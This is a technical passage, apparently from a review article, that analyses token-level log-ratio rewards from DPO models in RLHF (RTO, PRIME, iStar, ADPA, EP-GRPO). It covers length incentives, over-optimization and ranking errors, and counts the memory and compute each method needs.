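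DPO rewards also did worse in a more recent comparison, *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences. Log ratios from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, an open chat model, ranked 55.4% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 68.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a dedicated reward model of about the same size. The two models had different training data, so DPO may not explain the whole gap.

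### The incentive to write more or less

Ranking errors can also affect reply length, because the log-ratio rewards add up over a reply. With $\beta_1 = 0.05$ and a mean log ratio of +0.02 per token, every extra 100 tokens earn

$$0.05\times 0.02\times 100 = 0.1.$$

A reply at RTO's limit of 1,024 tokens would gain about 1.0 in reward this way. If the mean is −0.02 instead, every extra 100 tokens reduces the reward by 0.1, so the policy gets a higher reward by stopping early.

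A perfect DPO model wouldn't create this bias. At the true optimum, $\beta$ times the end token's log ratio equals that token's own reward minus the value of continuing. The end token would therefore cancel any credit that earlier tokens received for raising the expected reward when that reward never came. In practice, the policy may stop at points where few replies in the DPO model's training data end, and the end token's log ratio may not cancel that credit there.

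The direction of the incentive can also change during training. Suppose the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 at some position, and the DPO model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows the expected total reward from 100 such positions under three policies, using RTO's UltraFeedback coefficients.

| Policy | Probability of the first token | Mean log ratio | Log-ratio reward | Reward after the KL penalty |
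|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | −0.020 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| DPO model | 0.60 | +0.020 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| Best policy at a relative weight of 5 | 0.88 | +0.135 | +0.68 | +0.34 |

The change of sign holds more generally. When the policy matches the reference model, the mean log ratio is minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. When the policy matches the DPO model, the mean is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. The log-ratio reward therefore tends to favor shorter replies at the start of training and longer ones later, if the policy moves far enough toward the DPO model. This may be why Zhong and colleagues mention both extremely long and extremely short replies as risks.

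Changing the DPO loss so that preferred replies stay probable might reduce the early penalty on length, but it could also lower reward accuracy. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tested two such variants, DPO+SFT and DPOP, on UltraFeedback and two datasets that the models hadn't trained on. Both lost more reward accuracy than the other methods in the comparison. The evaluation divided each reply's reward by its length, which removes the direct gain from adding tokens, whereas RTO sums the per-token rewards.

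RTO relies on the sequence-level score to limit the incentive. The score doesn't automatically grow with each token, so a rambling reply can lose more from a lower score than it gains from extra log ratios. In the +0.02 example, extending a reply from 400 to 1,024 tokens adds 0.62 to the reward, so the total falls if the score drops by more than that. The protection is weaker if the reward model also favors long replies, which it could learn from labels with the same bias. Zhong and colleagues don't report an UltraFeedback run without the score, so it is unclear how much the score helps.

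RS-PPO removes the length incentive from the objective entirely, because subtracting the total at the last token makes the log-ratio rewards sum to zero for a reply of any length. Early updates may still favor the wrong length, because the whole subtraction falls on the last token. Until the critic learns to predict it, PPO penalizes ending a reply whose total log ratio is positive, which could encourage the policy to keep writing.

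On AlpacaEval 2, the length correction raises RS-PPO's score by 5.8 points and RTO's by 4.6. This weakly suggests that RS-PPO writes shorter replies than RTO, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

### Signs of over-optimization

Over-optimization would mean the DPO reward kept rising while an independent judge's ratings of the replies fell. The published RTO results don't show this. On UltraFeedback, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising with more data. On summarization, GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to the SFT model's while the DPO reward rose.

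These runs lasted only one epoch, which gave the policy less time to exploit errors. The small gains from further training suggest a plateau more than a collapse, but Zhong and colleagues give no scores for longer runs. In the iterative experiment by Lin and colleagues, performance with the DPO scorer also plateaued. The win rate rose by almost a point in the first round but by only 0.11 points in the second.

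AlignDistil provides the clearest warning, although it used a contrastive DPO reward and distillation instead of PPO. With a constant weight of 2.0, replies became almost twice as long while the length-controlled win rate rose, so a developer checking only the win rate would have missed the problem. A better test for RTO would track the DPO reward, reply length and human judgments over a much longer run.

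### How much the safeguards help

A small $\beta_1$ reduces the DPO model's errors along with its useful signal. Halving it to 0.025 would halve the length incentive and give the sequence-level score more influence. But if a developer also halved the KL coefficient $\beta_2$, the log-ratio reward and the KL penalty would keep the same relative strength, and only the sequence-level score would restrain the policy more than before.

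The KL penalty does not depend on the preference data, so a reply can be typical of the SFT model and still use wording that the DPO model scores badly. The penalty is also weak on UltraFeedback. In the two-token example, longer replies still give the policy a net gain after the penalty, even at the optimum.

The sequence-level score addresses the DPO model's weakness more directly, since such models handled new wording better in Razin and colleagues' tests. Its errors should therefore differ somewhat from the DPO model's, making it harder for a policy to exploit both at once. But RTO trains both scorers on the same pairs, so they learn the same labeling mistakes. The sequence-level models also fell to 66.5% on reworded replies, so adding one reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Another approach is to retrain the scorer during reinforcement learning as the policy changes.

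RS-PPO protects best against the DPO model's ranking errors, which can push PPO in the wrong direction during training but can't change which policy is best. However, the policy then depends entirely on a 1-billion-parameter reward model to score whole replies, and a long run could over-optimize for that model's scores instead.

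## Pipelines that retrain or regroup the log-ratio reward

Several later systems keep RTO's log ratio but change how it is trained or how the policy uses it. Some train the scorer on right and wrong answers instead of preference pairs, or keep training it while the policy learns. Others reward whole steps instead of single tokens, or use the ratio directly as an advantage. Most of the experiments are on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, so the results may not apply to chat.

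### Right and wrong answers instead of pairs

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and training one usually requires a label for every step. One automatic way to label a step is to have a language model finish the solution several times from that point and count the correct answers. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, this takes 80 sampled solutions per problem. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, avoid this cost by training a log-ratio reward on labels for whole solutions and then reading off the step rewards. They call the result an *implicit process reward model*. (*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any method that infers step rewards without step labels.)

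Their first proposition concerns the log ratios accumulated over the first $h$ tokens,

$$q_\theta(y_{1:h})=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}.$$

If $u_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio reward of the finished reply, then

$$q_\theta(y_{1:h})=\beta\log\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{1:h})}\big[e^{u_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

The expectation is over the reference model's possible continuations of the reply. In the proof, $e^{u_\theta/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole reply, which equals the ratio for the first $h$ tokens times the ratio for the rest. The second factor averages to 1 over the reference model's continuations because the scorer's probabilities for all continuations sum to 1.

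The partial sum is therefore a forecast of the finished reply's score, and each token's reward is the change in that forecast. The forecast is optimistic. For example, if $\beta=0.05$ and the reply is equally likely to end with a score of 0.1 or −0.1, the average score is 0 but the forecast is about 0.066.

A second proposition places the forecast between the average and the maximum of the possible scores. Yuan and colleagues argue that the forecast could therefore be more accurate than labels from sampled continuations, which tend to be too low when they use the average outcome and too high when they use the best one. But a value between a low estimate and a high one can still be less accurate than one of them.

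The first proposition also holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the token rewards are consistent with the scorer's ratings of whole replies, but not that those ratings are correct. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits only the log ratio of complete replies, but developers then use the model to score unfinished ones.

Since the proposition doesn't depend on the loss, developers can replace DPO's loss with another. The cross-entropy loss uses a label $l$, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one:

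$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}=-\,l\,\log\sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y)\big)-(1-l)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(u_\theta(x,y))\big).$$

This loss can learn from a single solution, whereas DPO needs a pair. It also depends on the sign of each log ratio, while DPO depends only on the difference between two of them. This makes easy problems awkward, because the scorer can't give every possible reply a higher probability than the reference model does. If nearly all the sampled solutions are correct, the scorer can raise their probabilities only by taking probability from text outside the sample.

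Yuan and colleagues trained scorers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. To test a scorer, they had a language model write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem and chose the solution whose lowest step reward was highest. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen solutions, averaged over three language models and the three sample sizes.

| Scorer | Training labels | Accuracy |
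|---|---|---|
| Log ratio, DPO loss | Right and wrong solutions in pairs | 50.4 |
| Log ratio, NCA loss | Right and wrong solutions in pairs | 49.4 |
| Log ratio, cross-entropy, balanced within each problem | Single solutions | 49.0 |
| Log ratio, cross-entropy | Single solutions | 48.4 |
| Log ratio, KTO loss | Single solutions | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, reimplemented | Steps, from sampled continuations | 47.8 |
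| AutoPSV, reimplemented | Steps, from another model | 45.7 |

The DPO loss scored highest, although differences of a point could be chance because every setting used the same 500 problems. Cross-entropy did better when data was scarce, and it still worked with one solution per problem. The log-ratio scorers also needed much less computation than Math-Shepherd, which used 38.8 times as much as the cross-entropy version for data collection and training.

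Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO version didn't improve its results. Adding chat pairs from UltraFeedback lowered the average by about 0.2 points, so general preference data didn't help with judging mathematics.

The best scorers were poor at solving the problems themselves. The starting model solved 45.2% of MATH-500, but the DPO version solved only 25.8% and the cross-entropy version 28.6%. This supports RTO's choice to start the policy from the SFT model and use the DPO model only for scoring.

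### PRIME: training the scorer alongside the policy

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement Through Implicit Rewards*, use an implicit process reward model during reinforcement learning and retrain it in every round. Their method, PRIME, starts the policy, the scorer and the frozen reference model from the same SFT model. The scorer and reference model agree at first, so every token reward is zero. Each round then has six steps:

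1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks them. A mathematics answer gets 1 or 0, and code gets the share of tests that it passes.
3. A filter removes problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
4. The scorer and the reference model run over the remaining solutions, which gives a log ratio for every token.
5. The cross-entropy loss updates the scorer on the same solutions and their outcomes.
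6. PPO's clipped objective updates the policy, with advantages that combine the token rewards and the outcomes.

The token rewards come from the scorer as it was before step 5. In an experiment from the first version of the paper, Cui and colleagues recomputed them after the update. This made the scorer more accurate on the samples, but the policy's training reward stayed about the same.

PRIME has no critic in its main version. It uses RLOO, a method that compares each reply with the other replies to the same prompt. With $K$ solutions per problem, the advantage of token $t$ in solution $i$ is

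$$A_t^i=\sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|}\gamma^{s-t}\Big[r_\phi(y_s^i)-\frac1{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\bar r_\phi(y^j)\Big]+r_o(y^i)-\frac1{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_o(y^j).$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the log-ratio reward, $\bar r_\phi(y^j)$ is its average per token in another solution, and $r_o$ is the checked outcome. If two of four solutions are correct, the outcome part is 0.67 for each correct solution and −0.67 for each wrong one. If a correct solution's rewards from some token onward fall a total of 0.2 below the baseline, that token's advantage is 0.47, so PPO still reinforces it, but less than it reinforces tokens with better continuations.

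PRIME applies the outcome reward to every token in full, without the decay that GAE causes in RTO. Any benefit from its token rewards must therefore come from something other than correcting that decay.

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base on 230,000 examples before reinforcement learning. The resulting SFT model averaged 28.8 on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. The table gives average scores on the same benchmarks after 240 training steps.

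| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only | With PRIME's token rewards |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

All four algorithms improved by 1.7 to 4.1 points. The 15.1-point gain in the abstract is the difference between the SFT model and PRIME after 592 steps, so it also includes the benefit of ordinary reinforcement learning.

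PRIME reached the final training reward of outcome-only RLOO in 40% of the steps and finished with a 6.9% higher reward. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds instead of 531, which is 28% longer (the paper says 24%), so PRIME reached the same reward in about half the time. It was still 3.7% ahead of outcome-only training in an 800-step run, and about 4.4% ahead with 16 solutions per problem. Training from the base model without fine-tuning improved faster but levelled off after about 50 steps.

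### Is PRIME's gain a shaping effect?

Cui and colleagues also tested the scorer as a baseline instead of a reward. They subtracted the log ratios accumulated before each token from the outcome:

$$A_t=r_o(y)-q_\phi(y_{1:t-1}).$$

This amounts to potential-based shaping. Subtracting the reply's total log ratio from the last token's reward, as in RS-PPO, would make the shaping rewards from token $t$ onward add up to exactly $-q_\phi(y_{1:t-1})$. The version scored 36.6, compared with 36.0 for REINFORCE and 37.8 for REINFORCE with PRIME's token rewards.

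With $\gamma=1$, the last two versions differ in that using the scorer as a reward gives every token the same local adjustment as using it as a baseline, plus the scorer's total for the whole reply. This is because the token rewards from $t$ onward sum to the reply's total log ratio minus the part accumulated before $t$. Shaping alone produced only a small gain here. Adding the total helped more, perhaps partly because it cancels the noise from earlier tokens.

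Subtracting the DPO reward from the total made almost no difference for RTO, probably because GAE kept RS-PPO's subtraction from reaching most tokens. In PRIME's test, the subtraction reached every token. This difference supports the suspicion that RS-PPO was in effect still optimizing the DPO reward, though the two tests used different tasks and scorers.

### Retrained and frozen scorers

To test whether retraining matters, Cui and colleagues built a stronger starting scorer, EurusPRM, using 500,000 additional solutions from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They ran PRIME with EurusPRM frozen, with EurusPRM retrained in every round, and with the usual scorer, which starts from the SFT model.

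The frozen scorer was accurate at first but became less accurate as the policy's outputs moved away from the scorer's training text. The retrained scorers became more accurate. Retraining EurusPRM also improved the policy's benchmark scores. The runs with and without retraining started with the same scorer, so comparing them isolates the effect of retraining.

The plain SFT scorer did better than either version of EurusPRM, even though it had not been trained to judge correctness at the start. Cui and colleagues suggest that it suits the policy's text better because it learns only from that text. If so, RTO's DPO model might be a worse starting point for a retrained scorer than the SFT model.

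Retraining doesn't remove every way to exploit a reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called PURE, which is motivated by the objection that summing future process rewards also sums their errors, so a policy can gain from a few steps with falsely high rewards. PRIME uses such a sum and has no KL penalty, so it relies on the outcome reward, clipping and retraining to restrain the policy.

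A frozen scorer can fail badly as a reward. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an ordinary process reward model, to reward mathematical solutions during GRPO. The policy stopped putting its final answers in the required box, and accuracy fell by 36.5 points to 4.3%. Adding the outcome reward left accuracy at 4.0%. Using the same model only as a baseline gave results equivalent to outcome-only GRPO.

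This experiment shows that including checked outcomes in the reward doesn't always make a frozen process reward safe. It wasn't a replication of PRIME, because the scorer was frozen and its rewards weren't log ratios.

### Rewards for steps, turns and segments

Agents that browse websites or play games alternate between actions and responses from their environment, so a natural unit of reward is the whole action. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) proposes a method called iStar that compares pairs of attempts at the same task and fits the scorer with a DPO-style loss. The reward for action $a_t$, after the observations $o_{1:t}$, is

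$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}.$$

An action may contain many tokens, and its reward is the sum of their log ratios. The environment's responses receive no reward. The denominator of each ratio comes from the policy before the current update, whereas RTO uses the frozen SFT model. The reward therefore measures whether an action looks better than what the agent would recently have done. In PRIME, Cui and colleagues tried a similar change of reference and got about the same training reward as with the SFT model.

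iStar's theory shows that its loss fits a Bradley-Terry model in which an attempt's value is the sum of its step rewards. Those step rewards are the log ratios themselves, so the result doesn't prove that they match how much each action contributed to success. Chance events in the environment can also affect which attempt wins.

In the iStar experiments, PRIME was a baseline and raised the starting agent from 21.5 to 81.5 on one measure and from 47.3 to 91.3 on another. This is outside evidence that PRIME can train agents in addition to mathematics models, but it doesn't isolate the value of token rewards, because the starting agent had no reinforcement learning. The iStar paper's description of PRIME as applicable only to binary outcomes is slightly too strict, since PRIME's own coding experiments used the share of tests passed. However, a reward outside the range from 0 to 1 wouldn't fit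 the cross-entropy loss.

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) assigns implicit rewards to whole conversation turns and tests them on mathematics tutoring and medical recommendations. It favors turns over tokens partly because token-level implicit rewards can fit their training data well and still generalize poorly, which agrees with the tests of DPO rewards on reworded replies.

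Segment rewards beat token rewards in Yin and colleagues' chat experiments, whereas Semi-RTO scored lower than RTO. The results may differ because Yin and colleagues' rewards are not log ratios. Their model learned to score segments, while Semi-RTO only delayed rewards that a DPO model had already divided among tokens. Yin and colleagues' result supports choosing the unit before training the scorer, but it doesn't show that summing DPO log ratios over segments would help.

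### A larger DPO model as the teacher

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, use the log ratio to train a student smaller than the models that supply it. They fine-tune a large teacher, keep a copy as the reference, and train the teacher further with DPO. The student writes a reply to each prompt, and the two versions of the teacher then evaluate every possible next token at every position. The method, ADPA, minimizes

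$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}-\gamma\sum_{h}\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s_h)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(a\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_h)},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on stored answers and $\gamma$ is now a weight, not a discount. Only the student changes during this stage.

ADPA uses the log ratio directly as the advantage, so it needs no critic and doesn't sum later rewards. This would be exact if both the DPO model and the student's future choices were optimal. However, a real student may not be able to continue a promising partial response well, and ADPA has no term that accounts for this.

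Without ADPA's fine-tuning loss, the objective at each position would be highest if the student gave all its probability to the token with the largest log ratio, however unlikely that token was under both teachers. RTO discourages this with a KL penalty, which ADPA lacks. AlignDistil avoids the problem by giving the student a complete probability distribution to match.

Gao and colleagues compared models on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark in which a strong language model grades replies from 1 to 10. DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score by 0.34 points but barely changed the scores of two smaller models. ADPA+, which first trains the student to match the DPO teacher's probabilities on both preferred and rejected replies, did much better.

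| Student | Change with DPO | Change with ADPA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Danube2, 1.8 billion parameters | +0.07 | +0.60 |
| Danube3, 500 million parameters | −0.02 | +0.21 |

These results are directly about chat preferences, but they don't separate the benefit of the log ratio from that of a 7-billion-parameter teacher or, for ADPA+, the initial round of distillation. With a small model, RTO would use the model's own DPO copy, which may give a much weaker signal.

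### The policy's own log ratio

*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate scorer. It builds on GRPO, which works without a critic. GRPO samples several solutions to a problem, standardizes their outcomes and gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a solution. The outcomes also provide no training signal when all the solutions are correct or all are wrong, which happened in 58.8% of the training steps in one of the paper's runs.

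EP-GRPO computes a signal from the current policy and the frozen reference model,

$$\tilde s_h=d\,\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling factor of 0.1 and $d$ is 1 for a solution that did better than its group and −1 for one that did worse. If the whole group has the same outcome, $d$ is 1 when the solutions are correct and −1 when they are wrong. The method standardizes the signal among tokens at similar stages of a solution, multiplies it by 0.2 and adds it to the outcome advantage. It also gives the outcome advantage more weight at tokens where the policy is uncertain.

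Yu and colleagues justify the signal with the proposition about implicit process rewards, but that argument is weak here because the identity holds for any two language models, and the numerator is the policy, which nobody has trained as a scorer. The ratio measures how training has already changed the policy. In a correct solution, the signal favors tokens that have become more likely and disfavors those that have become less likely, so it mostly amplifies earlier changes, while in a wrong solution it counteracts them.

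Their theorem describes the extra term as a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but by their formula this is true only when $d$ is −1. When $d$ is 1, the term rewards larger squared log ratios, which is consistent with the somewhat higher KL divergence they observed.

Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 8,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 18.14% with GRPO and 22.93% with EP-GRPO for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 27.11% and 30.34% for the 7-billion-parameter model. With the log-ratio signal alone, the smaller model reached 19.99%, so the signal accounts for less than half of the gain. The experiments used one random seed, updated only a small set of added weights, and had no PRIME baseline.

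The paper also reports a large gain in pass@16, which normally means the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts. For the 3-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, pass@16 was 9.69% with GRPO and 38.20% with EP-GRPO. These figures exactly match the chance of drawing at least one correct attempt when 16 are picked at random from the pooled 480 attempts at all 30 problems, with 3 correct attempts for GRPO and 14 for EP-GRPO. The gain therefore reflects the difference in average accuracy and doesn't show that EP-GRPO can solve more of the problems.

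### Chat preferences and checkable answers

The proposition about partial sums is purely algebraic, so it applies to chat as well as mathematics. Chat experiments also directly support ADPA and the segment rewards of Yin and colleagues, though only ADPA uses DPO log ratios.

PRIME's gains depend on checkable answers. Its scorer stays accurate because every new solution comes with a reliable label, but no program can label new chat replies as reliably. PRIME's design also allows a sequence-level reward model to supply the labels. Retraining the scorer on these labels would keep the token rewards in line with the reward model on the policy's latest text, which might fix one weakness of RTO's frozen DPO model. But the scorer would also learn the reward model's mistakes, and it would gain no new information about what people prefer. Fresh human comparisons would avoid these problems but require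 continuous labeling.

iStar's pairwise loss suits such comparisons better than PRIME's cross-entropy loss, because people can often say which of two replies is better when they can't say whether either is correct. Any term that depends only on the prompt also cancels in the pairwise loss, so the scorer doesn't have to learn a cutoff for acceptable replies.

EP-GRPO would be harder to adapt because it needs a reliable sign for each reply. If two chat replies have nearly equal scores, a small error in the reward model could flip the sign, which would reverse the direction of the log-ratio signal at every token.

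## Models, memory and compute

A frozen DPO model needs no gradients or optimizer, so it uses much less memory and compute than a scorer that keeps learning. But it is still a full-size language model that stays in memory throughout PPO training and must process every reply. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless describe RTO's overall resource use as comparable to that of standard RLHF.

### Models held during training

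PPO for language models usually uses four models: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. All four were 8B models in the standard PPO run on UltraFeedback. RTO adds the DPO model as a fifth, but its critic and reward model are 1B each, so its total parameter count is lower.

Memory use depends mostly on how many parameters are trained. A frozen parameter in a 16-bit format takes 2 bytes. A trained one takes about 16 bytes in the usual setup with the Adam optimizer: 2 for the working weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for Adam's two running averages. The table applies these figures to rounded model sizes. The last column assumes that the optimizer's 12 bytes per parameter are offloaded from the GPUs to the computer's main memory.

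| Method | Trained | Frozen | Total | GPU memory | With offloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 8B critic and reward model | 16B | 16B | 32B | 288 GB | 96 GB |
| RTO | 9B | 17B | 26B | 178 GB | 70 GB |
| PPO, 1B critic and reward model | 9B | 9B | 18B | 162 GB | 54 GB |
| Distillation without a critic | 8B | 16B | 24B | 160 GB | 64 GB |
| DPO alone | 8B | 8B | 16B | 144 GB | 48 GB |

RTO needs about 110 GB less memory than the PPO baseline. Its smaller critic saves 112 GB and its smaller reward model saves 14 GB, while the DPO model adds 16 GB. Plain PPO could use the same small critic and reward model. Compared with that setup, RTO adds the frozen 8B DPO model and one forward pass per reply. This increases memory use by about 10%, or 30% with offloading, because frozen weights then make up more of what remains on the GPUs.

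Zhong and colleagues trained on eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total. The weights and optimizer data would fit, but training also needs memory for intermediate results, so they had to offload Adam's data, split each batch into smaller pieces, and recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. Generation needs a cache for each unfinished reply and often a second copy of the policy. The table excludes the memory used for intermediate results and generation.

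The distillation row covers Yang and colleagues' method, with the DPO model as the teacher. The method ignores later rewards and takes its whole reward from the log ratios, so it needs neither a critic nor a sequence-level reward model. At a relative weight of 1, the reference model also cancels out, which saves another 16 GB. Matching the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, as AlignDistil does, takes more working memory. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each model produces about 131 million probabilities for a 1,024-token reply, or roughly 260 MB at 2 bytes each. RTO keeps only 1,024 numbers per model for the same reply.

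DPO alone can also run without the reference model during training. It trains on a fixed set of replies, so a developer can compute the reference log probabilities once and store them. RTO can't do this because its policy generates new replies throughout training.

LoRA also saves memory by freezing a model's original weights and training a small set of added ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the reference model as needing no extra memory with LoRA, since switching off the added weights restores it. If the DPO model were a second set of added weights on the same base, RTO's extra model would also take up very little memory, though it would still need its own forward pass. Zhong and colleagues trained all of the policy's weights.

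### Is the total cost comparable?

Zhong and colleagues argue that the smaller critic saves enough resources to offset both DPO training, which takes slightly more resources than training a reward model of the same size, and the training and running of the 1B reward model. They give no timings to support this argument.

A rough count of the arithmetic supports their claim for the baseline they chose. If one unit is the compute an 8B model uses for a forward pass over one reply, a training pass takes about three units, because the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. DPO needs about 8 units per preference pair, since each of the two replies requires a training pass by the DPO model and a forward pass by the reference model. Training an 8B reward model takes 6 units per pair, and training a 1B reward model takes 0.75.

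The next table adds the reinforcement learning stage. It assumes one new reply per prompt, one round of updates per batch and replies of similar length. Scoring includes the critic's predictions and the policy's own log probabilities. The table leaves out generation, which is the same for all three methods.

| Units of work per prompt | PPO, 8B parts | RTO | PPO, 1B parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on preference pairs | 6.0 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
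| Scoring the new reply | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Updating the policy and critic | 6.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Total | 16.0 | 15.4 | 6.4 |

RTO and the PPO baseline use nearly equal amounts of the compute counted here. RTO's savings come from its small critic and reward model, not from token rewards. Plain PPO with the same small models would need less than half as much compute as RTO. The difference is 9 units, of which 8 go to training the DPO model and 1 to running it. It is unknown how well PPO would perform in this setup.

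Running times would differ much less than these totals do, because generation usually takes up most of a PPO step. After training, they would not differ at all, because users run only the 8B policy.

### How long an extra scoring pass takes

Generation takes much longer than scoring because the GPUs have to reload the policy's weights for every token. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of RLHF running time. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) reports 64% to 82% for Llama-3.1-8B on eight GPUs, and the share rose as the limit on reply length was raised. A few long replies cause much of the delay. In one setting, each GPU's throughput fell from 13.71 trillion operations per second to 0.11 trillion while the last replies finished.

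Several papers time a forward pass similar to a DPO scorer's, but none of these measurements include a DPO scorer. In *VASPO* (2026), a teacher based on the 4B policy scores every token the policy generates. *ReDiPPO* (2026) times the critic's predictions for two 4B policies, and *DistFlow* (2025) times the reference model in its own software and in verl, a widely used training library. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives typical ranges for the reference model of a 70B policy.

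| Setting | Whole step | Generation | One scoring pass | Pass as share of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VASPO* | 412 s | 192 s | 22 s | 5% |
| *ReDiPPO*, ordinary model | 1,840 s | 1,032 s | 77 s | 4% |
| *ReDiPPO*, reasoning model | 9,629 s | 5,991 s | 323 s | 3% |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | 50–75 s | 30–45 s | 4–6 s | 8% |
| *DistFlow*, own software | 92 s | 29 s | 7 s | 7% |
| *DistFlow*, verl | 192 s | 42 s | 33 s | 17% |

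These figures suggest that a frozen DPO model the same size as the policy would usually make each step 3% to 8% longer. The 70B example is probably closest to chat, because it assumes 512-token replies, while most of the others involve reasoning tasks.

The 17% in verl comes mainly from moving data. The reference model's calculations took about 7 seconds, but sending the batch to the GPUs took another 25. With the reference and DPO models on the same GPUs, a developer could send each batch once instead of twice.

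A full-size critic takes considerably more compute than a frozen scorer. For the ordinary model in *ReDiPPO*, the critic's updates and predictions took 389 seconds, or 21% of the PPO step. This supports Zhong and colleagues' view that a smaller critic can save enough compute to offset the DPO model's scoring.

Updates can take longer than generation. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, a 1.5B policy wrote solutions of at most 380 tokens, and updates took 61% of the time in ordinary GRPO. An extra scoring pass should still add fairly little time in this case, since a forward pass needs about a third of the compute of a training pass.

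In the only direct comparison of running times, Jin and colleagues' mathematics experiment, RTO took 43% longer than PPO. One scoring pass probably doesn't explain all of the difference. RTO also used smaller batches, so it had to wait for the slowest reply and transfer new weights to the generation software twice as often.

Better scheduling could reduce the time spent waiting for scores. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sends a reply to the reward model in chunks while the policy is still writing it. It also starts a few extra replies in each step and carries unfinished ones over to the next. Together, the two changes made PPO training 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast. A DPO model would work well with chunked scoring, because a token's log ratio depends only on the text up to that token. However, Yan and colleagues tested only ordinary reward models and rule-based scores. Scoring during generation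 can also slow generation down if both compete for the same GPUs.

### Scorers that cost more

Scoring adds a lot of time to each training step when the scorer is much larger than the policy. In *PRPO* (2026), adding a frozen 7B process reward model raised the time per step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds. The experiments include a 1.5B policy, so the scorer may have been almost five times as large as the policy. RTO would have a similar problem if a developer used a large DPO model to train a small policy.

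Training the scorer alongside the policy can take even more time. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 1,068 seconds per step for PRIME and 272 for GRPO. Computing rewards and advantages took 475 seconds of PRIME's time and almost none of GRPO's. Cui and colleagues had measured an increase of only 28% for PRIME, so the overhead depends heavily on the implementation. RTO avoids this overhead because its DPO model stays fixed during PPO.

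### Preparation and tuning

Training the DPO model and the small reward model may take a modest share of RTO's total compute. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used 327 GPU-hours for continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization combined, and 1,697 for reinforcement learning. But its policy could write up to 16,384 tokens per reply, compared with 1,024 in RTO, so DPO training would probably take a larger share of the compute in RTO. A developer who already has a suitable DPO model can skip training one.

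Tuning could easily take more compute than scoring. Changing $\beta_1$, RTO's one extra coefficient, doesn't require a new DPO model, but each value needs its own PPO run, so trying three values triples the compute for reinforcement learning. DPO training also has a coefficient and a learning rate. Changing either means retraining the DPO model and then running PPO to see whether the new rewards are better. Distillation without a critic removes the critic's settings but still requires choosing the weight $w$.

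The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also limits the choice of scorer. If the policy writes "unhappy" as "un" and "happy" but another model treats it as a single token, the other model has no directly comparable probability for each of the policy's two tokens. The policy, reference model and DPO model therefore need the same tokenizer. A sequence-level reward model can use a different one because it returns a single score for the finished text.

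The critic makes a prediction at each of the policy's tokens, so it normally needs the same tokenizer too. RTO's small critic meets this condition because Llama 3.2 uses essentially the same vocabulary as Llama 3.

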